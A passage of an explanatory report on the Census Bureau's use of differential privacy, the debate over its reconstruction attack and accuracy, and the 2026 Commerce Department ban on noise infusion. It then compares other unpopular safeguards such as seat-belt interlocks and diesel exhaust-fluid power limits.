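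More importantly, converting rho to epsilon discards most of the guarantee. Terada and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to tell apart two versions of the census that differ in one record, and who accepts a false alarm 1% of the time. This attacker can detect the difference at most 70% of the time under the bureau's rho, whereas the announced epsilon would allow almost 100%. An ordinary epsilon of about 4.3 gives the same 70% limit. At false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, the equivalent epsilons are about 2.9 and 3.2. The protection was much stronger than an epsilon of 19.61 implies, but far weaker than with an epsilon of 1, which would let the same attacker detect the difference less than 3% of the time.

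The bureau also used more noise than its guarantee required, at least in a later and more detailed file from the same census. Su, Su and Wang (2026), in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, calculated the privacy loss exactly instead of using the bureau's upper limit, and found that the variance of the noise could have been 15% to 25% lower (a standard deviation about 8% to 13% lower) for the same protection.

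### The reconstruction experiment and its critics

The bureau justified the change mainly by running an experimental attack on its own 2010 data. Abowd and colleagues, who give the fullest account of the experiment, used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. For each block, software searched for a set of records of sex, age, race and ethnicity that fitted all these tables. The team then calculated how much any two solutions could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. An outsider could confirm this uniqueness from public data alone. Nationally, 92% of the reconstructed records matched the confidential census answers with age in bands, and 47% matched with exact age.

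The reconstructed records had no names, so the team linked them to commercial databases from around 2010 of people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. This produced 166 million links, and the race and ethnicity were right for 68 million (41%). To imitate a better-informed attacker, the team repeated the test with identities, sexes and ages from the census itself. This produced 268 million links, of which 78% were right.

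Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) had already objected to earlier results from the experiment. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, they pointed out that the bureau had not compared its matches with random guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks with the national mix of ages and sexes, searched them for 10,000 random combinations of age and sex, and found a match 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right in 77.8% of cases. Chance alone should therefore produce matches on all four traits about 40.9% of the time, compared with the 46.48% the bureau had reported.

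The bureau had also tested swapping half of all households, and the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. Ruggles and Van Riper took this to suggest that most matches were accidental. They acknowledged that in blocks with fewer than ten people, guessing found the right age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the reconstruction matched all four traits for about 20% of people. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, added that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables and attach different identities to the records, so matches from any one reconstruction prove little.

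Abowd and colleagues then ran the missing comparison between the reconstruction and simple guessing, and overall the results support the critics. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each block was right for 46% of the links to commercial data, compared with 41% for the reconstruction. With the census's own list, guessing was right for 77% and the reconstruction for 78%. However, the team faulted Ruggles and Van Riper for letting one real person count as a match for many simulated ones, which inflates the role of chance.

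Their main answer is that national averages hide the people at risk. Guessing works for residents who resemble their neighbours, and as in Lincoln County, such guesses do not depend on anyone's own answers. The team therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block and who were the only person there of their sex and age band. The blocks with a single solution contained 3.4 million such people. The attacker with the better list could link 2.4 million of them, and the reconstruction gave the right race and ethnicity for 95%. Guessing the most common answer was right for 2.5%, and guessing in proportion to each group's share of the block's population was right for 20%. Muralidhar's objection does not apply to these blocks, because no alternative reconstruction exists.

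This convincingly answers the main point, since swapping was supposed to protect exactly these people. Swapping still had some effect, because 28% of the group could no longer be linked to any record on their own block. The threat also depends on the attacker's information. With the commercial data, the attack correctly revealed the race and ethnicity of 560,000 people in this group. Ruggles and Van Riper doubt that anyone would go to such trouble for facts that are often available elsewhere. The bureau's team replies that the same method could expose a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they did not test this. All of them were bureau employees or contractors when they did the work.

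They also tried other protections on the 2010 data, again with the better-informed attacker:

| Protection | People linked, out of 3.4 million | Share with race and ethnicity right |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 2.4 million | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of housing units at random | 3.2 million | 97% |
| Swapping 50% of housing units at random | 2.0 million | 78% |
| The 2020 system | 0.7 million | 22% |

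Under the 2020 system, the attacker succeeded about as often as proportional guessing would, even with the large privacy-loss budget the bureau chose. Swapping half the housing units protected people less and made most statistics far less accurate. Withholding tables under the 1980 rules would have removed up to 88% of the block-level tables that states need for redistricting. The experiment therefore supports adding noise over the older methods, as long as the bureau keeps publishing so much detail about such small places.

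### What the noise did to accuracy

Before the system became final, the bureau ran the 2010 census through successive versions and released the results as demonstration data, so that anyone could compare them with the published 2010 figures. *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities in the United States* (Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery, 2020) recalculated death rates using data from an early version. The rates changed more for Black and Hispanic people than for White people, and more in sparsely populated areas than in cities.

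Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test for redistricting in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*. They used two versions of the April 2021 demonstration data, one with an epsilon of 12.2 and a noisier one with 4.5. The population count for the average precinct, a local voting area, was off by 18 people (1.0%) in the first version and 33 (1.9%) in the second. To see how such errors add up, they had a computer draw between 10,000 and 200,000 realistic district maps for each dataset. The maps covered seven states and offices from school boards to Congress.

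Maps that looked balanced on the noisy data were often several times further from equal population on the original 2010 data, and the discrepancy was largest for small districts. This matters because most states balance their congressional districts to within one person. In some places, the noise also changed the number of districts with a majority of minority voters. In the East Ramapo, New York, school district, where a court had found a violation of the Voting Rights Act, the noisy data led to an undercount of minority voters and fewer majority-minority districts.

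Equality to within one person was always partly a fiction, since the Supreme Court demands it even where the gap is smaller than the census's own expected error. The evidence of bias is more serious. Random noise raises and lowers counts equally often, but later adjustments raise any count that falls below zero. If a block has no Hispanic residents, noise of minus three is adjusted back to zero, while noise of plus three can stand. Small counts therefore tend to rise, and because totals must add up, larger counts elsewhere have to fall. Kenny and colleagues found that the system moved people between areas in a way that made precincts look less racially and politically varied than they were.

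In June 2021, partly in response to this study, the bureau raised epsilon from 12.2 to 19.61 and changed the adjustments. According to the bureau, this reduced total error for areas larger than roughly a block group (a cluster of neighbouring blocks) but increased it for single blocks.

The changes addressed some objections. Early versions undercounted Black residents of small areas, which made their rates of early death look too high, but a later version performed about as well as data without the noise. *Reconstruction of age distributions from differentially private census data* also reports that county estimates by age improved markedly between two releases, with far fewer errors above 100%.

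The objection about small groups still applied after the retuning. Demographers who tested the final settings on 2010 data found that county figures for the total population and for White residents stayed close to the published ones. For Black, Hispanic and American Indian residents, both the counts and the growth rates differed significantly from the published figures, and the discrepancies rose steeply from urban to rural counties. As with hamlets, the populations involved are often small. In nearly two-thirds of cases, a county's population of a given race or ethnicity was under 1,000 in 2020. A larger privacy budget reduces these errors, but at any setting the same amount of noise distorts a count of 50 more than a count of 50,000.

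However, outside researchers could compare the new figures only with the old published ones, which contained errors from swapping. Swapping targeted households that stood out, so it probably distorted counts of small minorities more than most. Some of the measured discrepancy may therefore be error in the old figures. Abowd and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Christ, Radway and Bellovin, which found that differential privacy could serve redistricting about as well as swapping did while protecting people better.

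### Why statisticians and data users talked past each other

The bureau handled the announcement badly. In July 2018 it asked the public which census data they used and how. Bouk and boyd note in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* that the bureau did not mention it was preparing a major change in how it produced the data. Its chief scientist, John Abowd, explained the plan on a government blog a month later.

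To understand the quarrel that followed, boyd and Sarathy drew on four years of fieldwork, including 47 interviews, and showed drafts to 54 people on different sides. One of them had also worked on open-source software for differential privacy, so they were not entirely detached. Government scientists said they had expected users to appreciate learning about the limits of the data. Some did, but many could not believe the bureau meant to alter the answers it had collected, and seemed not to know it had done so before.

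In their account, users had relied on a "statistical imaginary", a shared picture of the census as a set of exact facts. Secrecy around swapping had helped preserve that picture. The new method came with a published budget and code, so its error was visible from the start. Statisticians compared the noise with other ways to protect the data and with the errors in every census, such as missed people, while users compared the noisy figures with the 2010 tables, which they treated as the truth.

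boyd and Sarathy included Kenny and colleagues in this criticism. In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation* (2023), Kenny and colleagues replied that their main goal was to evaluate a policy, which is worth doing even without a perfect truth to compare it with. They have a point, because mapmakers use the published figures as they stand, and a change in those figures has consequences whether or not the old ones were right. But the comparison cannot establish how much accuracy the census lost, because nobody outside the bureau knows how wrong the 2010 figures were.

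The bureau's openness improved the safeguard but also made it easier to attack. Kenny and colleagues could find the bias only because the bureau had released demonstration data, and their work helped correct the system. No outsider could have done the same for swapping. But critics could now cite an error of 18 people per precinct, while the size of the errors from swapping had not been published. boyd and Sarathy warned that politically motivated outsiders can exploit such disagreements among experts. The Commerce Department's ban came four years later.

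## The census: how the ban on noise came about and what it did

Demographers and mapmakers had complained for years about how the noise affected figures for small places. But the campaign that preceded the ban focused mostly on a claim that the noise had caused Republican states to lose seats in Congress.

### From a lawsuit in Alabama to a viral post

In 2021 Republican officials in Alabama sued the Census Bureau to keep differential privacy out of the figures that states use to draw voting districts. They eventually dropped the case, as Michigan Public recounts, and states drew their new maps from the noisy data.

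The issue returned in August 2025, when the Center for Renewing America published a brief against differential privacy. Russell Vought, the White House budget director who later cancelled the software attestations, had founded this think tank. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork 2026) quotes the brief's complaint that even if the census asked about citizenship, the method would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". Differential privacy is meant to prevent people from learning such facts about individuals. Cynthia Dwork, one of the method's inventors, replies that the census law already forbids the bureau to publish anything that identifies a person.

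In September 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued in Florida on behalf of clients that included a student Republican club and, later, Byron Donalds, a Republican member of Congress. The suit challenged the bureau's use of differential privacy and imputation. Imputation fills in missing answers, and the bureau had used it for dormitories, nursing homes and similar places that it knew were occupied but could not count. The *Plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2025) argued that Florida would have gained two more House seats without the two methods.

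Senator Jim Banks of Indiana brought the claim to a mass audience that October. He wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and posted the letter on X, accusing the Biden administration of using "a shady 'privacy' formula" that he said had miscounted 14 states and given Democrats extra seats. The post drew more than 8.5 million views, according to Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*. As WUSF (2025) pointed out, the bureau had decided during Trump's first term to use these methods.

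Lutnick's department banned noise eight months after Banks's letter. It has not said that the campaign prompted the ban, so the evidence for a link is circumstantial: the timing, the shared complaints and Vought's position in the government.

### Whether the noise moved seats in Congress

The noise did not change how many House seats any state received, because the state totals that decide the seats contained none. It also could not have affected those totals, because the bureau published them on April 26, 2021, and its officials did not choose the final noise settings until June.

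The Trump administration's own lawyers explained this to the Florida court on December 19, 2025, less than six months before Lutnick banned noise. In the *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed on Lutnick's behalf, they wrote that differential privacy "was not used in any way on the apportionment count". They also called the risks of disclosing private census information "serious" and described noise as a way to publish figures for small areas safely.

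Steven Ruggles, the University of Minnesota historian who had disputed the bureau's reconstruction experiment, told Talking Points Memo that getting rid of differential privacy "will have no impact on anything political". His judgement is more persuasive because he is a critic of the method. One of his reasons is that the adjustments are too small to matter, but a stronger reason is that the state totals are exact. New York missed the last House seat by 89 people, so even slight noise in the state totals might have given that seat to a different state.

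Banks's figure of 14 states does correspond to real errors in the count. After each census the bureau surveys a sample of households to estimate how many people it missed or counted wrongly. In 2022 it reported that it had undercounted six states and overcounted eight. Florida's estimated undercount was 3.48%, or about 760,000 people, far more than the 171,561 additional people the state needed for another seat. But these errors arose while the bureau was collecting the data, before it added noise. The survey cannot show what caused a state's undercount, though the pandemic made the 2020 count unusually hard. Imputation for group housing is also unlikely to have caused Florida's undercount, since it added 16,500 people to the state's total, the second-largest gain of any state.

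A milder version of the claim concerns districts within states, where the noise did affect the data. Kenny and colleagues had shown that it could make district populations unequal, but inaccuracy in small areas does not imply that Democratic states gained at the expense of Republican ones. The Florida plaintiffs produced no estimate of the error in their own districts.

A three-judge court dismissed their case on February 3, 2026 because they had sued too late. Two weeks later they filed the *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), which bases its claims on imputation. The *Intervenors' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2026), from opponents who had joined the case, states that the new complaint "drops any challenge to Differential Privacy". Contrary to these filings, Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* still describes the case as an attack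 on both imputation and differential privacy.

The court dismissed the new version on July 7, this time because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury they could sue over. They appealed to the Supreme Court, where the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* lists only imputation and lateness as the questions to decide. The justices were due to discuss the appeal on November 13, and the Supreme Court's docket, *No. 26-205* (2026), listed no decision two weeks later. The plaintiffs had abandoned the argument about noise almost four months before the Commerce Department imposed its ban.

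### What the order requires

Department Administrative Order 216-26, issued on June 4, 2026, covers every statistical product that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product, release to the public. The Department of Commerce ranks the permitted methods as follows:

1. Coarsening is the preferred method for all products.
2. Suppression, which means withholding figures, is a last resort. The bureaus may use it only where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of the product.
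3. Noise infusion "shall not be used for any statistical product".

The order makes no exception for products that the two permitted methods would ruin. It adds that nothing in the policy should be read to conflict with the law, so the duty of confidentiality still applies in full. Before releasing each product, the directors of both bureaus must check with the department's lawyers which laws apply to it.

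The ban covers much more than differential privacy. The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset, which does not obviously describe swapping, since swapped records are real. But the Census Bureau interprets the ban as covering both swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), so it cannot go back to swapping, the method it used before 2020. The ban also rules out the simpler noise that the bureau had added to its Quarterly Workforce Indicators since 2002 with little controversy.

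The ban still allows some uses of noise. Published products such as the 2020 census tables stay as they are, and the bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise. Some employment statistics rely on state records supplied under agreements that require noise, so noise will still be used in those statistics until the agreements change. Outside researchers and bureau staff may use other methods in papers that carry a disclaimer.

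### The defence of the order and the objections to it

Kristen Eichamer, a spokesperson for the Commerce Department, told Michigan Public that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion—even when not mandated by law" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics. She did not respond when asked for examples. The order gives some idea of the legal argument, since it states that different laws protect different products and do not all require the same level of secrecy. A bureau that added noise everywhere might therefore protect some data more than Congress required.

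The Census Bureau calls the order "a positive shift" and describes accuracy as its top priority. It concedes that coarsening and suppression can reduce the available detail, especially for small places and groups, where the risk to confidentiality is highest.

A better argument for coarsening than either body has made is that a range is vague but true. A reader who sees "10 to 19 residents" knows that the recorded number is in that range, whereas a noisy figure looks exact but is usually a little wrong. Non-statisticians may reasonably find the range more honest, and Brookings' *What's the noise?* notes that the order's supporters consider the older methods easier to understand.

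Nathan Goldschlag, an economist who spent nearly 17 years at the bureau, also has some sympathy with the department's aim. In *A new threat to economic data*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, he writes that statistical agencies often withhold too much data and that politicians may reasonably push them to release more. But he thinks the ban will have the opposite effect, because the confidentiality laws have not changed and an agency that loses one way of protecting data will have to publish less.

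John Abowd, who led the bureau's move to differential privacy, expects the same for redistricting. He told Michigan Public that the bureau would have to redesign its 2030 redistricting data completely and that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". He thinks most mapmakers would find the result unusable. Abowd is defending his own work, but his team's test of the 1980 rules for withholding tables supports the general point.

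The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) disputes that the ban will make the figures more accurate. Rounding a single count to the nearest ten, for example, produces errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9 people, about twice that of Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1. The noise grows when many tables share one privacy-loss budget, so rounding will sometimes be more accurate. The better method depends on the product, and a blanket ban prevents the bureau from choosing.

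Dwork and the many researchers who signed the same statement go further and accuse the department of acting out of political interest and skipping legally required procedures. The procedural charge is doubtful if it refers to notice and comment, which internal orders do not normally require. A better legal objection might start from a statute that the order cites. The statute makes each statistical agency responsible for adopting sound procedures, "as enabled by the head of the parent agency". A court could ask whether forbidding an agency's main method is consistent with enabling it to adopt sound procedures.

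The order is poorly supported as a correction of a mistake. The bureau had already reduced several of the 2020 system's faults by adjusting it. Neither the order nor the bureau's explanation includes an estimate of how much privacy or detail the public will lose, or discusses whether a larger privacy-loss budget would have addressed the complaints.

### How grouped tables can still disclose

Coarsening can also fail to protect people and businesses. Goldschlag gives the example of breweries. If a county has only one, publishing the number of brewery workers there reveals how many people that firm employs. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn the size of their competitor's. If the bureau withholds the figure, a person who wants to open a brewery knows less about the local market.

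Dwork and the co-signers extend the example to show that grouping businesses together is not always enough. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The bureau publishes no figure for any single business, only totals for pairs. Suppose the true numbers of employees are 12 at the North Bend brewery, 5 at its bottler, 20 at the South Bend brewery and 8 at its bottler. The tables then look like this:

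| Published total | Businesses included | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A. North Bend, beer-related | North Bend brewery and bottler | 17 |
| B. South Bend, beer-related | South Bend brewery and bottler | 28 |
| C. Brewing, whole county | Both breweries | 32 |
| D. Bottling, whole county | Both bottlers | 13 |
| E. Publicly owned, whole county | North Bend brewery and South Bend bottler | 20 |

The first four totals aren't enough to work out each business's staff. Staffs of 11, 6, 21 and 7 would fit them equally well, because A and B must add up to the same number as C and D, so one of the four adds no information. The fifth total, E, makes the calculation possible. Adding A and E counts the North Bend brewery's staff twice and each bottler's staff once, and subtracting D removes the bottlers' staffs. Half of 17 + 20 − 13 is 12, the brewery's staff. Subtracting 12 from A, C and E gives the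 staffs of the other three businesses.

The order also permits rounding. If all five totals were rounded to the nearest ten, a reader could work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 8 and 16 employees. But each additional table about the same businesses can narrow that range, just as overlapping tables exposed individual residents in the 2010 census. To be safe, the bureau would have to round more heavily or publish fewer tables. In County Business Patterns, the real series behind the example, the bureau has instead multiplied each business's employment by a random number close to one. Anyone who solved the equations would recover only the altered figures.

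### What has happened since June 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis dropped its plan to start using noise. On June 10, six days after the order, it published its yearly figures on new foreign investment without noise.

So far the ban has most disrupted the American Community Survey, which asks a large sample of households each year about income, housing, education and other topics. By August the bureau had postponed the survey's one-year results indefinitely, according to the Association of Public Data Users, which also expected effects on the five-year results before the end of 2026. Bureau officials conceded in August that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The bureau does not expect to finish moving the survey to permitted methods until 2029.

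For the 2030 census, the bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027 and ask for comments. Small places have the most to lose. Kansas alone has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and the association warns that even county-level figures may be hard to publish there. Officials can apply to use the confidential records in secure research centres, but few rural governments have the staff or money to do so. The association also cites reports that the government is using the order, which was meant to give the public more accurate data, as a reason to drop some demographic questions from the census.

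Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has written to the agencies to ask what evidence supported the order and which experts they consulted. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have challenged it in court. Data users who sued would face an argument the Justice Department used against Donalds in Florida, that poor data is not an injury unless a plaintiff can name something they did, or failed to do, because of it.

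A later administration could revoke the order with a signature, but replacing what it removed would take longer. The next president takes office in January 2029, a little over 14 months before the 2030 count, which the bureau began planning in 2019. The bureau has also lost experienced staff in the current administration's cuts to the federal workforce.

### Why the method was easy to ban

Congress requires census answers to stay confidential but leaves the method to the executive branch. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore ban noise, the main protection, without changing the statute, and opponents of noise did not have to argue against privacy itself. Officials in the same department had chosen the method and its settings, so no outside body had to agree to the change.

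Epsilon, the most important setting, was very hard to defend in public. The value the bureau announced made the protection look far weaker than it was. Explaining why takes a good deal of mathematics, while Banks could allege in one sentence that a secret formula had stolen seats.

The people whom the noise protected had no reason to defend it, because they could not tell that a table would have exposed them without it, and no group represents them. Researchers and local governments did know that the noise affected their work.

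danah boyd, who had studied the quarrel between the bureau and its users, published a book in 2026 about the civil servants who produce the census. Hardy (2026), in *Counted*, introduces it as an account of people who work "increasingly under duress". Its title, *Data Are Made, Not Found*, expresses an idea that the bureau had never got across to many users: every census figure depends on decisions about whom to count where, how to fill gaps and how to hide individuals.

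Many of the estranged users objected once they saw what would replace the noise, and the Association of Public Data Users notes that even critics of the 2020 system are deeply worried by the ban. Users had changed the bureau's mind before. In early 2022 it proposed to round wages and withhold more local detail in the public files of the Current Population Survey, the source of the unemployment rate. Users protested, and by December the bureau had backed down and found less damaging alternatives. In 2026, however, users learned of the ban only after it had taken effect.

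## Safeguards that inconvenience the user: seat-belt interlocks and diesel engine limits

An interlock is a device that stops or limits a machine until a safety condition is met. One that keeps a car from starting bothers everyone who drives the car, whereas census noise bothered mainly researchers and mapmakers, since few other people use census tables.

Interlocks work because users can't easily ignore them, and they are unpopular for the same reason. They slightly inconvenience every user at each use, including careful people who would have been safe anyway. When a sensor wrongly detects a problem, the machine won't run even though the user has done everything right.

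### The 1974 seat-belt interlock

From August 1973 the Department of Transportation let car makers choose between passive restraints, such as air bags, and ordinary belts with an interlock, as the Supreme Court later described in *State Farm*. Most chose the interlock, so most buyers of 1974 models got one.

A switch in the front seat detected a person's weight, and another detected whether the belt was fastened. The starter worked only if the occupants sat down before buckling up, so drivers could not leave a belt permanently fastened behind them. But a dog or a bag of groceries could also trigger the seat switch, so some owners had to fasten the belt around their shopping before they could drive home. If a switch failed, the owner could open the bonnet and press an override button that allowed a single start.

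The interlock got more people to wear belts. In *Safety Belt Use in Automobiles with Starter-Interlock and Buzzer-Light Reminder Systems* (1975), Leon Robertson reported that about 59% of the drivers he observed on the road in interlock cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a warning light. The rest of the interlock drivers were unbelted, even though their cars were designed not to start unless the driver buckled up. Some owners had disconnected the wiring, and others unbuckled once the engine was running.

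Congress abolished the interlock requirement in October 1974, little more than a year after the first equipped cars went on sale. The law barred NHTSA from requiring or accepting interlocks, and from requiring a warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. It also gave Congress a veto over any later standard that manufacturers could meet with something other than belts. Drivers' anger at the interlock therefore led Congress to restrict a much milder device as well, and to make air bags harder to require. Secretary Coleman suspended the passive-restraint rule in 1976 because he expected public resistance, which the interlock had recently met.

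Congress met only part of the test for a justified reversal, because it had good evidence of a fault but did not try to repair it. Better seat sensors would have stopped groceries from triggering the interlock, and a longer buzzer would have annoyed drivers without stranding them.

The limit on buzzers lasted 38 years. Car makers could still install longer reminders voluntarily, and around 2000 Ford introduced a chime that repeated at intervals if the driver stayed unbuckled. Williams, Wells and Farmer (2002), in *Effectiveness of Ford's Belt Reminder System in Increasing Seat Belt Use*, found belt use of 76% in cars with the chime and 71% in those without. That gain was much smaller than the interlock's, partly because most drivers were wearing belts by then, but the chime did not provoke a public backlash.

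Congress lifted the buzzer limit in 2012 and told NHTSA to write a rule on rear-seat reminders by 2015. The agency published the rule in January 2025 and included stronger warnings for the front seats. The published timetable gave manufacturers until September 2026 for the front seats and September 2027 for the rear. NHTSA can now accept an interlock from a manufacturer that wants to use one, but it still cannot require one.

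### Diesel trucks that slow down

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which form smog and damage the lungs. Most modern trucks remove them with diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water that breaks down into ammonia in the hot exhaust. A catalyst then helps the ammonia convert the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

The engine doesn't need the fluid to run, so a driver could save money by leaving the tank empty. In *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), the Natural Resources Defense Council and seven other environmental groups report that a gallon costs $3.50 and treats about 50 gallons of diesel. That is seven cents per gallon of diesel, or about $1,050 a year for a truck that burns 15,000 gallons. Repairing a broken system can cost much more.

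The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore had manufacturers program their engines to lose power in stages, a process truckers call a "derate". The driver first saw a warning, and then the engine lost part of its pulling power. If the driver did not refill the tank or repair the fault, the truck slowed to as little as 5 miles per hour, sometimes within hours.

A driver who runs out of fluid can buy more at a truck stop, but a faulty sensor can cause the same loss of power with a full tank, and the driver cannot fix it at the roadside. A trucker may then miss a delivery and have to pay for a tow, and a farmer's tractor may stop in the middle of the harvest.

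In August 2025 the EPA issued guidance that dealt with much of this complaint. It encouraged, but did not require, manufacturers to update the software in existing vehicles so that drivers had more time to reach a workshop. With the update, a heavy truck could travel about 650 miles with only a warning light before losing a moderate share of its pulling power. It would slow to 25 miles per hour only after about 8,400 miles, or four working weeks.

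Eleven months later, on July 9, 2026, the EPA announced a proposal to end the power limits altogether. It said the proposal would save truckers $12 billion (Guthrie, 2026, *EPA unveils proposal to save truckers $12B, eliminate DEF deratements entirely*). That figure is not an estimate of what the power limits alone cost, because the proposal would make several other changes. For example, it would drop a planned extension of the warranty on pollution controls (Wolfe, 2026, *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*) and reduce the mileage over which trucks built in 2027 must meet emission limits (Law360, *EPA Floats Compliance Changes To Truck Emission Regs*).

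The proposal keeps the numerical limits on nitrogen oxides. At the announcement, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said, "These rules do not reduce the emission requirement" (Guillén and Anchondo, 2026, *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule*). The agency said almost 90% of the expected pollution reductions would remain.

Zeldin's statement is accurate about what a manufacturer must show to sell an engine. But the engine passes its tests with fluid in the tank, and once the truck is on the road, only the driver can keep the tank full. The power limit gave drivers a reason to do so. Without it, a truck certified as meeting the emissions standard could exceed that standard every day of its life. NRDC and its allies say that running without fluid can increase a truck's emissions by up to 100 times.

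They also calculated what would happen if some heavy trucks ran without fluid, using two assumptions about how much each of those trucks would emit:

| Share of heavy trucks without fluid | Extra nitrogen oxides, 2027–2055 | Increase over expected emissions | Premature deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 to 4.3 million tons | 21% to 38% | 16,200 to 37,300 |
| 20% | 23.8 to 42.0 million tons | 211% to 372% | 156,000 to 347,000 |

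A small share of trucks can raise emissions this much because the rest of the fleet is now fairly clean. Each truck without fluid would add roughly 10 to 19 times what an average truck emits, calculated by dividing the increase by the share of trucks without fluid.

The 2% and 20% shares are assumptions made by opponents of the proposal. Many drivers would presumably keep buying a fluid that costs seven cents per gallon of diesel, especially if they work for large companies that worry about inspections. Even so, the 2% case requires little cheating. It also casts doubt on the EPA's figure of almost 90%, because the groups say the agency did not try to measure how the changes would affect emissions.

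The EPA has a good case against stranding a driver over a bad sensor, but the 2025 guidance had already offered a fix for this problem. Eleven months was a short time to judge it. If the agency had to defend ending the limits in court, *State Farm* would require it to explain why a long warning followed by a mild loss of power is not enough.

On November 16, fleets were still waiting for the final rule, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026). Eight days later, FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) called the rules "down-to-the-wire", with some of the new engines possibly only weeks away. The EPA does not appear to have issued the rule by early December.

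### Start-stop, a feature that no rule required

Governments can also encourage a device without requiring it, but drivers may not notice the difference. Start-stop systems switch off a car's engine at a red light and restart it when the driver is ready to move. In 2012 the EPA began giving manufacturers that installed them an "off-cycle" credit towards meeting its greenhouse gas limits. Manufacturers could leave the feature out and meet the limits in other ways, and about 40% of new cars do not have it.

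EPA withdrew the credit on February 12, 2026 and announced this in *Administrator Zeldin Eliminates Off-Cycle Credit for Almost Universally Hated Start-Stop Feature* (2026). In the same release, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the feature "an idiotic start-stop requirement that every driver hates". Zeldin said he had heard complaints about it in all 50 states, that it wore out batteries and that it brought "no measurable pollution reductions". An engine that is off burns no fuel, so how much a car saves depends on how long it spends standing still.

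Start-stop is a borderline case of a technical safeguard, since the government neither required nor used it. It is included here because it shows that a device can annoy drivers without being compulsory. Drivers felt the engine cut out at every red light and had no reason to know whether the cause was a law, a credit or the manufacturer's marketing. The 1974 interlock was similar, since the rule had offered car makers an alternative that few took.

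The complaint about start-stop also helped the government present a much larger decision. The EPA was repealing its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles that day, which made the start-stop credit worthless. Zeldin could have let the credit lapse without comment, but the agency issued a separate press release about it, probably because far more people have an opinion about start-stop than about the legal basis for regulating carbon dioxide.

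### The mandate to detect impaired drivers

A 2021 law is a test of whether inconvenience can defeat a safeguard before anyone has used it. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act directs the Department of Transportation to require new cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. In its report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was over the usual legal limit for alcohol. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year.

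Congress avoided one of the interlock's faults by requiring a "passive" system, which works without the driver having to do anything. MADD's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023) stresses that the law does not require breathalysers that drivers must blow into. Courts do order such devices for people convicted of drunk driving, and NHTSA considers them effective. These court-ordered devices have caused much less controversy, no doubt because they inconvenience only people who have broken the law.

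A passive system spares drivers the daily chore, but it can still raise false alarms. Sensors in the cabin might measure alcohol in the air or through the skin, and cameras might check a driver's eyes, face or steering for signs of impairment. NHTSA's first notice on the rule, in January 2024, listed avoiding false positives among the unsolved problems, along with telling drunkenness from drowsiness or distraction. Two years later, the agency had not found a product on sale that could detect alcohol impairment both passively and accurately.

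Accuracy is so hard to achieve because almost every trip is a sober one. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that there were 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one for every 1,800 trips. Suppose that every car has the system and that it makes mistakes equally often with sober and impaired drivers. The results would be roughly as follows:

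| Accuracy | Sober trips stopped each year | Share of all stops that are false | False stops for a sober driver who makes three trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 227 million | 64% | One a year |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 15% | One every 9 years |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 2% | One every 91 years |

At 99.9% accuracy, nearly two out of three stops would therefore involve a sober driver. NHTSA gives a lower figure for errors at that level, "millions to tens of millions" a year, perhaps because it was thinking of the period when only some cars would have the system. The agency knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9%. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the agency that even 99.99% would be unacceptable and that it should strive for 100%, which no sensor can achieve.

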